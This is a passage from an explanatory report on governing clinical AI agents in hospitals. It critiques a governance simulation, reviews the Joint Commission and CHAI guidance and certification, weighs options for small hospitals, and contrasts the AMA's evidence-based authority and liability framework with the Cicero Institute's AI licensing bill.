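These assumptions largely determine the result. UALM starts at 50% of its full effectiveness and reaches 97% in the sixth month, for an average of 78%. Multiplying that average by the assumed detection rates gives 61% to 72%, close to the simulated rates of 62% to 74%. The fall in incidents therefore mostly reflects how effective the researchers assumed UALM to be. Their conclusion that a register alone is insufficient also follows largely from their assumptions, since they designed the register-only condition to miss most problems.

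The paper's robustness tests don't solve this. Prakash and colleagues made problems more or less frequent and let the number of agents grow faster, and UALM still cut incidents by at least 56%. But more frequent problems affect governed and ungoverned hospitals alike, so the percentage would barely change. The result's high statistical significance isn't evidence about real hospitals either, because a simulation's designers can run it as many times as they want.

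How fully the hospital adopted UALM had a much larger effect. With the default assumptions, there were 0.111 incidents per agent per month at the end, compared with 0.186 if adoption stalled at around 74% of full effectiveness. The paper says that stalling erases about 80% of the benefit, but its own figures imply a loss of a little under half. A 60% reduction to 0.111 means a starting rate of about 0.28, so the stalled hospital would still have a third fewer incidents than one with no governance.

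The model is still useful as a list of things to measure. Prakash and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of agents with a named owner, the time it takes to revoke a retired agent's credentials, and the share of actions with a recorded policy decision. A hospital could collect all three within a month and learn more about its own agents from them than from the simulation. The targets appear demanding, since even with UALM in place, only about one in five simulated hospitals met all seven targets for the second of four maturity levels within six months.

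### What the Joint Commission recommends

Hospitals that want an outside opinion on their governance can now ask the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor. In September 2025 it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

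1. AI policies and governance structures, with a designated leader who has technical expertise and regular reports to the board
2. Patient privacy and transparency, including telling patients when AI directly affects their care, where appropriate
3. Data security and limits on how vendors may use data
4. Ongoing quality monitoring
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events to an independent organisation, so that other hospitals can learn from them
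6. Risk and bias assessment, with tests on local patients where possible
7. Education and training

The guidance recommends that hospitals base their monitoring of a tool on how close it is to decisions about care and what could happen if it performs badly. They should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often, and can check administrative ones periodically. It also recommends that they agree with vendors on who monitors what, and set up a way to learn about updates that need an unplanned check.

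Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to document how users will get role-specific training and information about each tool, to consider AI literacy and change management for all staff, and to decide which tools require training before launch or at regular intervals. They set no minimum hours and don't require hospitals to test whether staff can catch a tool's errors. A hospital could therefore follow the guidance with a short video, even though physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable to faulty advice after 20 hours of training.

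The guidance covers predictive and generative tools but doesn't mention agents. Many of its recommendations still apply to them, such as naming a responsible person and watching for updates. Its monitoring advice suits agents less well. An appointment agent is administrative, so a hospital might reasonably check it every three months, but an agent like Beacon's would have finished all 100,000 entries long before the first check. How often a hospital monitors an agent should also depend on how many actions the agent takes and how easily staff can reverse them.

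### From guidance to certification

CHAI followed up in June 2026 with governance playbooks, which more than 100 health care organisations helped develop. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their eight subjects: AI policy, organisational structure, resources, lifecycle management, risk and impact assessments, data management, third parties, and education and feedback. The playbooks include examples and tools that a hospital can adapt to its existing processes.

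Days later, the Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification. The certification is voluntary and open to organisations without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It covers five areas: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and evaluation; and transparency, education and training. These don't single out agents either. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that reviewers may look for written policies on permitted and prohibited uses, a plan for dealing with bias, staff training, and support for patient education and consent.

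The certification applies to the organisation, not its products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the certification also does not evaluate whether particular uses are appropriate. A certified hospital could therefore still choose a poor agent or give a good one too much authority. Hospitals shouldn't present the certificate to patients as proof that their AI is safe, and vendors shouldn't present a customer's certification as an endorsement of their product.

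Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first organisation to earn the certification. It announced this on 29 July (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026), and Healthcare Dive also reported it. The health network says it gives staff general AI literacy training and continuing training for their roles.

Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, Joel Klein, described the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The reviewer chose one AI tool from the organisation's inventory and followed it from purchase to daily use, a method called a tracer that is also used in ordinary hospital surveys. The reviewer asked for the vendor contract, the data behind the evaluation, the implementation process and the risk rating, then talked to people who used the tool or were supposed to. Klein said these conversations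 could show whether staff followed the tool slavishly or didn't know it existed. An emergency nurse said they treated the tool's output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

Tracers are a good way to find out whether a policy affects daily work. A hospital can write a monitoring plan and never carry it out, and an inspector who only reads documents would miss this. But a tracer covers only a few tools in depth, so a reviewer who traced five of CommonSpirit's 260 tools would leave 255 unexamined.

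The method also starts from the inventory, so the reviewer can't choose a tool that the hospital has failed to list. That is a serious gap when staff so often use unapproved tools. Reviewers could also ask nurses and doctors on a ward which AI tools they used that day, then check whether each one is in the inventory. For agents, they could compare the inventory with the accounts that can write to patients' records. They should also ask an owner to demonstrate the stop control, preferably on a weekend.

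The Joint Commission's certificate may come to matter more to hospitals. National Law Review expects the 2025 guidance to inform future accreditation, which hospitals take much more seriously than the certificate, partly because accreditation can affect their eligibility for Medicare payments. If the Joint Commission makes these standards a condition of accreditation, small hospitals will need a realistic way to meet them.

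### Can small hospitals do this?

A large health system can spread the cost of lawyers, data scientists and security specialists over dozens of hospitals, but a rural hospital with 25 beds may have two people in IT and no data scientist. Joyce and colleagues warn that without technical support for such hospitals, an "AI divide" will grow and leave some communities behind.

The evidence on how governance capacity varies with hospital size is weak. A 2026 survey by KLAS Research and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a health system in Pittsburgh, found that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it (Pennic 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). Testing is therefore a widespread problem, but an overall figure can't show how much worse it is for small hospitals. The UALM simulation can't show this either. Its 150-bed hospital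 reached the second maturity level in 18.5% of runs and its 800-bed hospital in 21.1%, but both were modelled with the same ability to detect problems, which is what small hospitals are most likely to lack in reality.

The model also assumes that doubling the number of agents makes the work of governing them about two and a half times as large. This may be true of coordination, but it leaves out the fixed cost of having staff who can do the job. A small hospital that spent 20 hours assessing each of ten AI tools, and then two hours checking each one every three months, would need 280 hours in the first year, or about one day a week for 35 weeks. The hospital might find the time, but no single employee is likely to understand drug safety, contract law and model testing.

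The Joint Commission has tried to keep its requirements manageable. Its guidance doesn't require a separate AI team, and encourages hospitals to use their existing quality and safety structures and to get monitoring help from vendors. Ken Grubbs, who oversees accreditation and certification there, told Healthcare Dive that the certification avoids being too prescriptive and that the Joint Commission made changes after organisations commented on the work involved. Flexible rules reduce paperwork but don't supply the missing skills, and if they become too flexible, the certificate will be weak evidence that a hospital can control an agent.

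WellSpan's chief operating officer, Kasey Paulus, advises community hospitals to start with low-risk tools that bring quick, visible benefits, and to develop their governance before trying anything complex. This is sensible, but a hospital that has safely introduced a scheduling tool still may not know how to test an agent that orders blood tests.

Shared services are a more promising solution. Joyce and colleagues describe several networks through which hospitals already exchange experience, including the Health AI Partnership and the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Network. Children's hospitals have a consortium called KidsX, with more than 25 members. The American College of Radiology also runs a registry that automatically collects data on how certain imaging tools perform at participating hospitals. Each hospital receives its own results, and the combined data can reveal trends sooner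 than one hospital's data could. A similar registry for agents could warn every member when an update caused errors at one of them.

A group of small hospitals could also pay for one team to review contracts, test new versions and assess security. If ten hospitals use the same EHR and want the same agent, the team would have to do much of this work only once. Each hospital would still have to decide for itself whether its workflow is suitable, name an owner, train the staff, provide people for the exception queue and make sure somebody local can stop the agent at night.

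Sharing has risks. Ten hospitals that rely on one team will all repeat its mistakes, and local managers may treat its approval as a reason not to check the agent themselves. Hospitals may also hesitate to share error reports that someone could use to sue them, so Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider liability protections for sharing safety information. Even so, a shared team that misses some problems is better than leaving ten hospitals with nobody qualified to test an agent.

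A hospital that can't get such help should keep its agents at A2 or below for clinical work and limit the number of drafts to what its staff have time to read. It may have to decline a useful product for a year or two. A hospital isn't ready to let an agent act alone if it can't name the person who would stop that agent outside normal working hours.

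## The American Medical Association's framework and the dispute over licensing AI

A hospital that lets an agent act alone also has to decide how much authority to give it and who is accountable if a patient is harmed. The AMA published proposals on both questions in October 2026. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has a rival plan under which states would license companies to treat patients through AI.

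### Authority earned through evidence

On 13 October, the AMA released its framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the framework's main principle, which is that an agent should have to earn clinical authority with evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well. The AMA applies this principle through four questions, which cover the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them, and who is accountable for its actions (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*).

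Suppose a clinic wants an agent to adjust lisinopril for patients who measure their blood pressure at home. If a patient's two-week average is too high, the agent raises the dose from 10 mg to 20 mg, sends the prescription to a pharmacy and messages the patient. No clinician approves the change first, so the agent is A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. Utah's draft law, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, would probably class the agent as a directive system, because it acts under a written protocol before review.

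The clinic should define the task narrowly. "Managing blood pressure" could mean choosing a first drug, adding a second, raising a dose or stopping treatment, and an agent that does one of these well may do another badly.

The patient's situation matters just as much. A dose increase that suits a 50-year-old with healthy kidneys could cause a frail 84-year-old to fall. Lisinopril can also raise potassium, so the agent should not act without a recent blood test.

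Evidence should come from the same task and similar patients. A high score on medical exam questions doesn't show that the agent will notice a missing potassium result. The clinic could instead run the agent in shadow mode for a few months and compare its proposed changes with decisions physicians made without seeing them. Because the AMA wants authority to be maintained as well as earned, the clinic would have to keep checking the agent after launch and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

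The accountability question is the hardest, and the AMA published a separate brief on it on 29 October.

### Who answers when nobody broke a rule

The brief assigns responsibility based on each party's authority, the information it had and its ability to prevent or reduce the harm. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, developers are responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they deploy it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The brief covers decisions and actions as well as failures, according to Muoio (2026) in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, which matters because an agent can hurt someone without malfunctioning.

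Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the agent finds that a 71-year-old man's home blood pressure readings average 148/88. His last blood test was normal and nothing in his chart rules out a higher dose. Acting within its permissions, the agent raises his dose and tells him to take two of his 10 mg tablets until the new prescription is ready. Two days earlier, however, an urgent care centre gave him a diuretic for swollen ankles, and the drug isn't in the clinic's chart. The combination lowers his blood pressure too far, and on Sunday he faints and breaks his hip. The nurse who reviews the agent's changes doesn't see this one until 8 a.m. on Monday.

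Under the AMA's test, the physician on duty that weekend should bear little or no responsibility, since they didn't know about the change and had no chance to stop it. The clinic had much more control. It let the agent raise doses on a Friday evening with no review until Monday and didn't require a check of pharmacy dispensing records. The clinic should therefore bear most of the responsibility, and the physician who approved the protocol may share some.

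Small changes to the facts would shift the answer:

| If instead | More responsibility falls on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent received the dispensing record but ignored the diuretic | The developer | It built the check, and the data were there |
| The developer had warned that the agent sees only the clinic's own medication list | The clinic | It knew about the gap and could have closed it |
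| The man reported dizziness on Saturday and the on-call doctor dismissed the alert | The doctor | They had the information and time to act |
| The same doctor received 300 alerts that day | The clinic | Nobody could meaningfully judge that many |

The last row shows why the word "meaningfully" matters so much to physicians. Under that wording, a hospital could not make a doctor responsible for hundreds of decisions just by putting them all in the doctor's inbox.

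The test is a sensible way to divide blame among professionals, but it helps the injured man less. He doesn't have the agent's logs, and each party has a reason to blame the others. A hospital could deal with this by agreeing to compensate patients first and recovering the developer's share afterwards. The brief is also only a proposal, and courts will decide the cases.

### Writing the permissions down

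The clinic in this example would have had a better chance of spotting the gap if it had written down exactly what the agent could do and why that was safe. Liu and Liu designed their automation scope of practice and autonomy safety case to record this. The safety case must link the agent's permissions to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks.

Each entry covers one task and one action. Liu and Liu assign it an autonomy level and describe how strongly the software influences the decision, how long its role lasts and how much its scope can adapt. An agent that kept adjusting a dose for a year would need a different entry from one that increased it once, because its role lasts longer, even if every individual step looked the same.

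The table below shows what the two documents might contain for the blood pressure agent. The figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and action | Raise lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg, send the prescription and message the patient |
| Patients | Adults under 75 who have taken 10 mg for at least four weeks; no pregnancy, kidney disease or recent falls |
| Information required | Twelve home readings from the past two weeks, a blood test from the past three months and that day's dispensing record |
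| Limits | One increase per patient, 20 patients a day, Monday to Thursday before 3 p.m. |
| Evidence | 1,000 proposals in shadow mode, compared with physicians' independent decisions |
| Remaining risk | The patient may take a medicine that no record shows, or measure their blood pressure wrongly |
| Downgrade to A2 | The model changes, or physicians disagree with more than 2% of a monthly sample |
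| Suspend | A patient comes to serious harm, or no named clinician is available to respond |

Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that support them fail. Withholding affects one case, such as a patient whose potassium result is missing. After a downgrade, the agent still drafts changes, but a clinician has to approve each one. Suspension stops the work altogether. These options make it easier to respond early, because a clinic that can only switch the agent off may wait until it is certain something is wrong.

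Downgrading an agent also requires staff to review its changes. If the agent makes 20 changes a day and each takes five minutes to review, the clinic must find 100 minutes of a clinician's time on the day the agent returns to A2. The daily limit on changes should therefore not exceed the number staff could review. An agent that makes 500 changes a day can't realistically return to human approval, even if its safety case includes that option.

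These documents would probably have helped the man with the diuretic, since the dispensing record would usually have shown the drug and the agent could not have acted on a Friday. But the right condition is easy to write in hindsight, and a clinic that had never thought about outside prescriptions could have filled in every row and still missed the problem. Nobody has yet shown that using the documents prevents harm.

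### Can anyone take the action back?

Another approach is to set an agent's permissions according to whether staff can undo its actions. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, recommends weighing this alongside how serious the action is. An agent might then book appointments on its own but need approval for anything permanent. This approach is attractive because a hospital can't anticipate every mistake, but it can correct one if the action is reversible.

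An action taken in software can be reversible even when its effects are not. In the example, the clinic could cancel the prescription until the pharmacy dispensed it, and could perhaps delete the message from the patient portal. But if the man read the message at 6:10 p.m. and took a second tablet, deleting it on Monday would not help. A correction might help if he read it in time, but he might miss it.

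Reversibility therefore depends on how long an action takes to have its effect and how long someone takes to notice a mistake. The man took the extra tablet within minutes, but the clinic's first review came 62 hours later, so the message was in practice irreversible once he read it.

The clinic could lengthen the first interval by holding dose messages until a clinician is on duty. Better still, the agent could first ask whether the patient has started any new medicines or felt dizzy. The clinic can't take back that question once the patient has read it either, but asking does no harm and might have revealed the diuretic.

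Hospitals also have to consider how serious an error would be, separately from whether it can be reversed. A message giving the wrong floor for an appointment can't be undone once read, but it may only delay the patient by five minutes. A message wrongly telling someone that they have cancer could cause great distress, even if the clinic corrects it within the hour. Hospitals should require approval for messages that change treatment or deliver serious news, and let agents send routine ones without it.

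### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The AMA's framework assumes that agents will work under health systems and physicians. The Cicero Institute instead wants states to license a new kind of provider, a company that delivers clinical services through AI. Legislators introduced earlier versions of its bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The Iowa version used the same category of licensed company. A legislator also submitted a draft of the proposal, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that adopts model policies for state lawmakers.

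Version 2.1 appeared in September. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the text of version 2.0 from August, sets out how a company would get a licence:

1. The state has 30 days to say whether the application is complete, then 90 days to decide. It gets another 30 days if the project needs a research ethics review.
2. If the state misses the deadline, the company receives a provisional licence automatically after swearing that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This automatic licence lasts for up to 90 days or until the state decides.
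3. The ordinary provisional period lasts two years. The state can limit the service to certain regions, conditions or numbers of patients, and can require physicians to review a set number of cases first.
4. The company receives a full licence if its service performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same or a similar specialty, and meets the state's other safety benchmarks. It can apply to convert early.

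The blood pressure agent would need a licence for supervised autonomy if a clinician could intervene, or a licence for full autonomy if not. Either licence would let it order prescription drugs other than controlled substances. Companies must report on their performance every year, and the state can suspend a licence if safety declines.

This process is more careful than "a licence in 90 days" suggests, but some of its safeguards have large exceptions. Regional and numerical limits don't apply to patients who have a physician's referral and meet one of several criteria, such as having multiple chronic conditions or living in an area short of health professionals. Many people with high blood pressure also have diabetes, so the number of patients might exceed a cap of 500. The state's requirements for physician review would still apply to the exempt patients.

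The bill also requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their software's logic for two years, so the state can replay a decision. It exempts parts the company can't access, such as a general-purpose language model run by someone else, even though in many agents that model makes the decision the state would want to examine.

New restrictions would be hard to pass. Any rule that materially restricts AI providers would need a two-thirds vote from a nine-member advisory board appointed by the governor, so four members could block it. The state could still refuse or suspend one company's licence, but would have to support its decision with substantial evidence.

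### What the licence would cover

In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* presents the policy as clarifying the technology's boundaries. The accompanying press release distinguishes AI that supports health care from the practice of medicine.

The policy doesn't quite address the Cicero Institute's bill, which would license a company, not software, as a new type of provider rather than as a physician. The AMA's October framework also uses the word "licensure", but according to Nonalgorithmic, a footnote defines it as authorisation to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". The AMA would therefore license a function rather than a provider.

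These may overlap more in practice than they seem to. A licensed company could use its AI only within the model's validated specifications and intended use, so a blood pressure service couldn't simply start treating cancer. But the company would gain a direct legal relationship with patients and a route to insurance payments, and other licensing boards could not restrict the use of its services.

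The biggest disagreement is over the burden of proof. Under the AMA's principle, an agent has no authority until there is evidence to support it. The Cicero Institute's bill presumes that AI services are authorised "unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified". With a new agent, there may be too little data to show whether it is safe. Even 250 Utah renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a serious error rate of 1.2%. That uncertainty is a reason to wait under the AMA's principle, but it makes a restriction hard to justify under the bill.

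The AMA has the better position on this point, because the company has the data and can pay for more. A regulator that must prove a specific risk before acting depends on information from the companies it regulates.

### Access, safety and accountability

The Cicero Institute's best argument is about access. *The AI Clinical Services Act*, its summary of the case for the bill, cites struggling rural hospitals and months-long waits for specialists. A patient with untreated high blood pressure is already at risk, so delaying a useful service is risky too. The bill's introduction adds that without a licence, AI services have no route to reimbursement and may have to charge patients directly, which excludes people who can't pay.

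A defender of the AMA's approach can reply that clinics don't need a new type of provider to use agents. A rural clinic could authorise the blood pressure agent for one function and care for more patients with the same staff. That doesn't help people who live too far from any clinic or can't get an appointment, so the Cicero Institute's argument remains strong in their case.

The AMA's approach is safer because it ties authority to evidence about a particular function. The Cicero Institute replies that unregulated consumer apps are already giving patients advice, so it is safer to bring AI under state supervision. But its bill doesn't cover much of that advice, because it exempts software that makes suggestions about chronic, non-critical conditions, even directly to patients, as long as the user decides what to do. An app that suggested doubling a dose of lisinopril could still operate without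 a licence.

The arguments about accountability are more evenly balanced. The bill would give the man with the broken hip one obvious company to sue, which would have a duty of care and be required to carry malpractice insurance. Under the AMA's test, he might have to work out which of three parties was at fault. But Nonalgorithmic argues that a regulator can examine and discipline a physician and ask them to explain a choice, whereas the bill licenses a company while software makes the decision. The bill also protects the company's medical director from automatic liability for what the AI does.

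Compensation may also be inadequate. During the provisional period, the bill caps damages for non-economic harm, such as pain, if the company has substantially complied with the law and was not grossly negligent. This cap would hurt a retired man more than most people, because he has no lost wages to claim. The bill gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable insurance, though cover must take account of the number of patients. If one faulty update led to ten claims of $1 million each, a policy of that size would pay for three.

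Utah's draft law suggests a better combination. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the law would hold the company responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. Patients would know whom to sue, and companies would have a strong reason to prevent harm.

### Who stands to gain

The AMA represents physicians, who could lose income and authority if companies treat patients directly. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA describes the profession's core responsibilities as enduring, and Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the association insists physicians can't be replaced. In its 2025 comments on the federal AI plan, the AMA also supported limits on physicians' liability for AI errors. Its liability brief fits that aim, though the principle that people should answer only for what they can control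 is reasonable in itself.

The Cicero Institute is open about its bill's commercial purpose. Its January memo (Cicero Institute, 2026) promises legal certainty for investors, a path to reimbursement and "white spaces" where startups could deploy highly autonomous products without waiting years for federal clearance. The bill says that regulation should not protect the economic interests of traditional health professions. In Nonalgorithmic, the physician Azra Bihorac responds that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance mandates plainly serve AI companies.

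Neither side's interests make its arguments wrong. But they are a good reason for someone else to design the tests and publish the results.

### Claims that a state could test

Several of the disputed claims are about facts, and a state could check them during a provisional period:

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Licensed AI improves access | Open the service in randomly chosen counties first, then compare how many people there and elsewhere have their blood pressure under control |
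| It reaches people who lack care | Record how many users had no regular clinician and how long they had waited |
| It performs as well as a prudent clinician | Have independent physicians judge dose changes without knowing who made them, and count falls and hospital admissions |
| Testing one function doesn't show that another is safe | Run the agent on a second drug in shadow mode and compare its error rates |
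| The damages cap attracts companies | Compare applications in similar states with and without a cap |

The third test needs a lot of cases. Suppose clinicians make a serious error in 1% of dose changes and the agent does so in 0.5%. By a standard calculation, the state would need about 4,700 dose changes in each group, all from different patients, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular service could reach that number within two years, but a pilot limited to a few hundred patients could not.

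The state would also have to set a numerical threshold for "reasonably prudent". *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. Regulators should choose the threshold before they see a company's results.

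One state's choice could affect others, because the bill would generally require a state to accept a company licensed elsewhere under substantially similar rules, unless those rules were materially less protective. Companies would then have a reason to apply first in the state with the easiest test. State rules already vary widely. Tanner cites Manatt Health figures showing that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026.

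A national body could set common tests for AI agents. Bergman and colleagues have proposed that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. This would avoid 50 separate state evaluations of the same agent, but a mistake by the national office would affect every state at once.

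No trial can determine whether some medical decisions should belong to a person even if software makes them equally well, but states could still learn what patients prefer. The bill requires fully autonomous services to tell patients that they may seek care from a human, but this is a limited choice if seeing a human costs more or means waiting three months. A pilot could offer some patients both kinds of care at the same price and with the same wait, and record which they choose.
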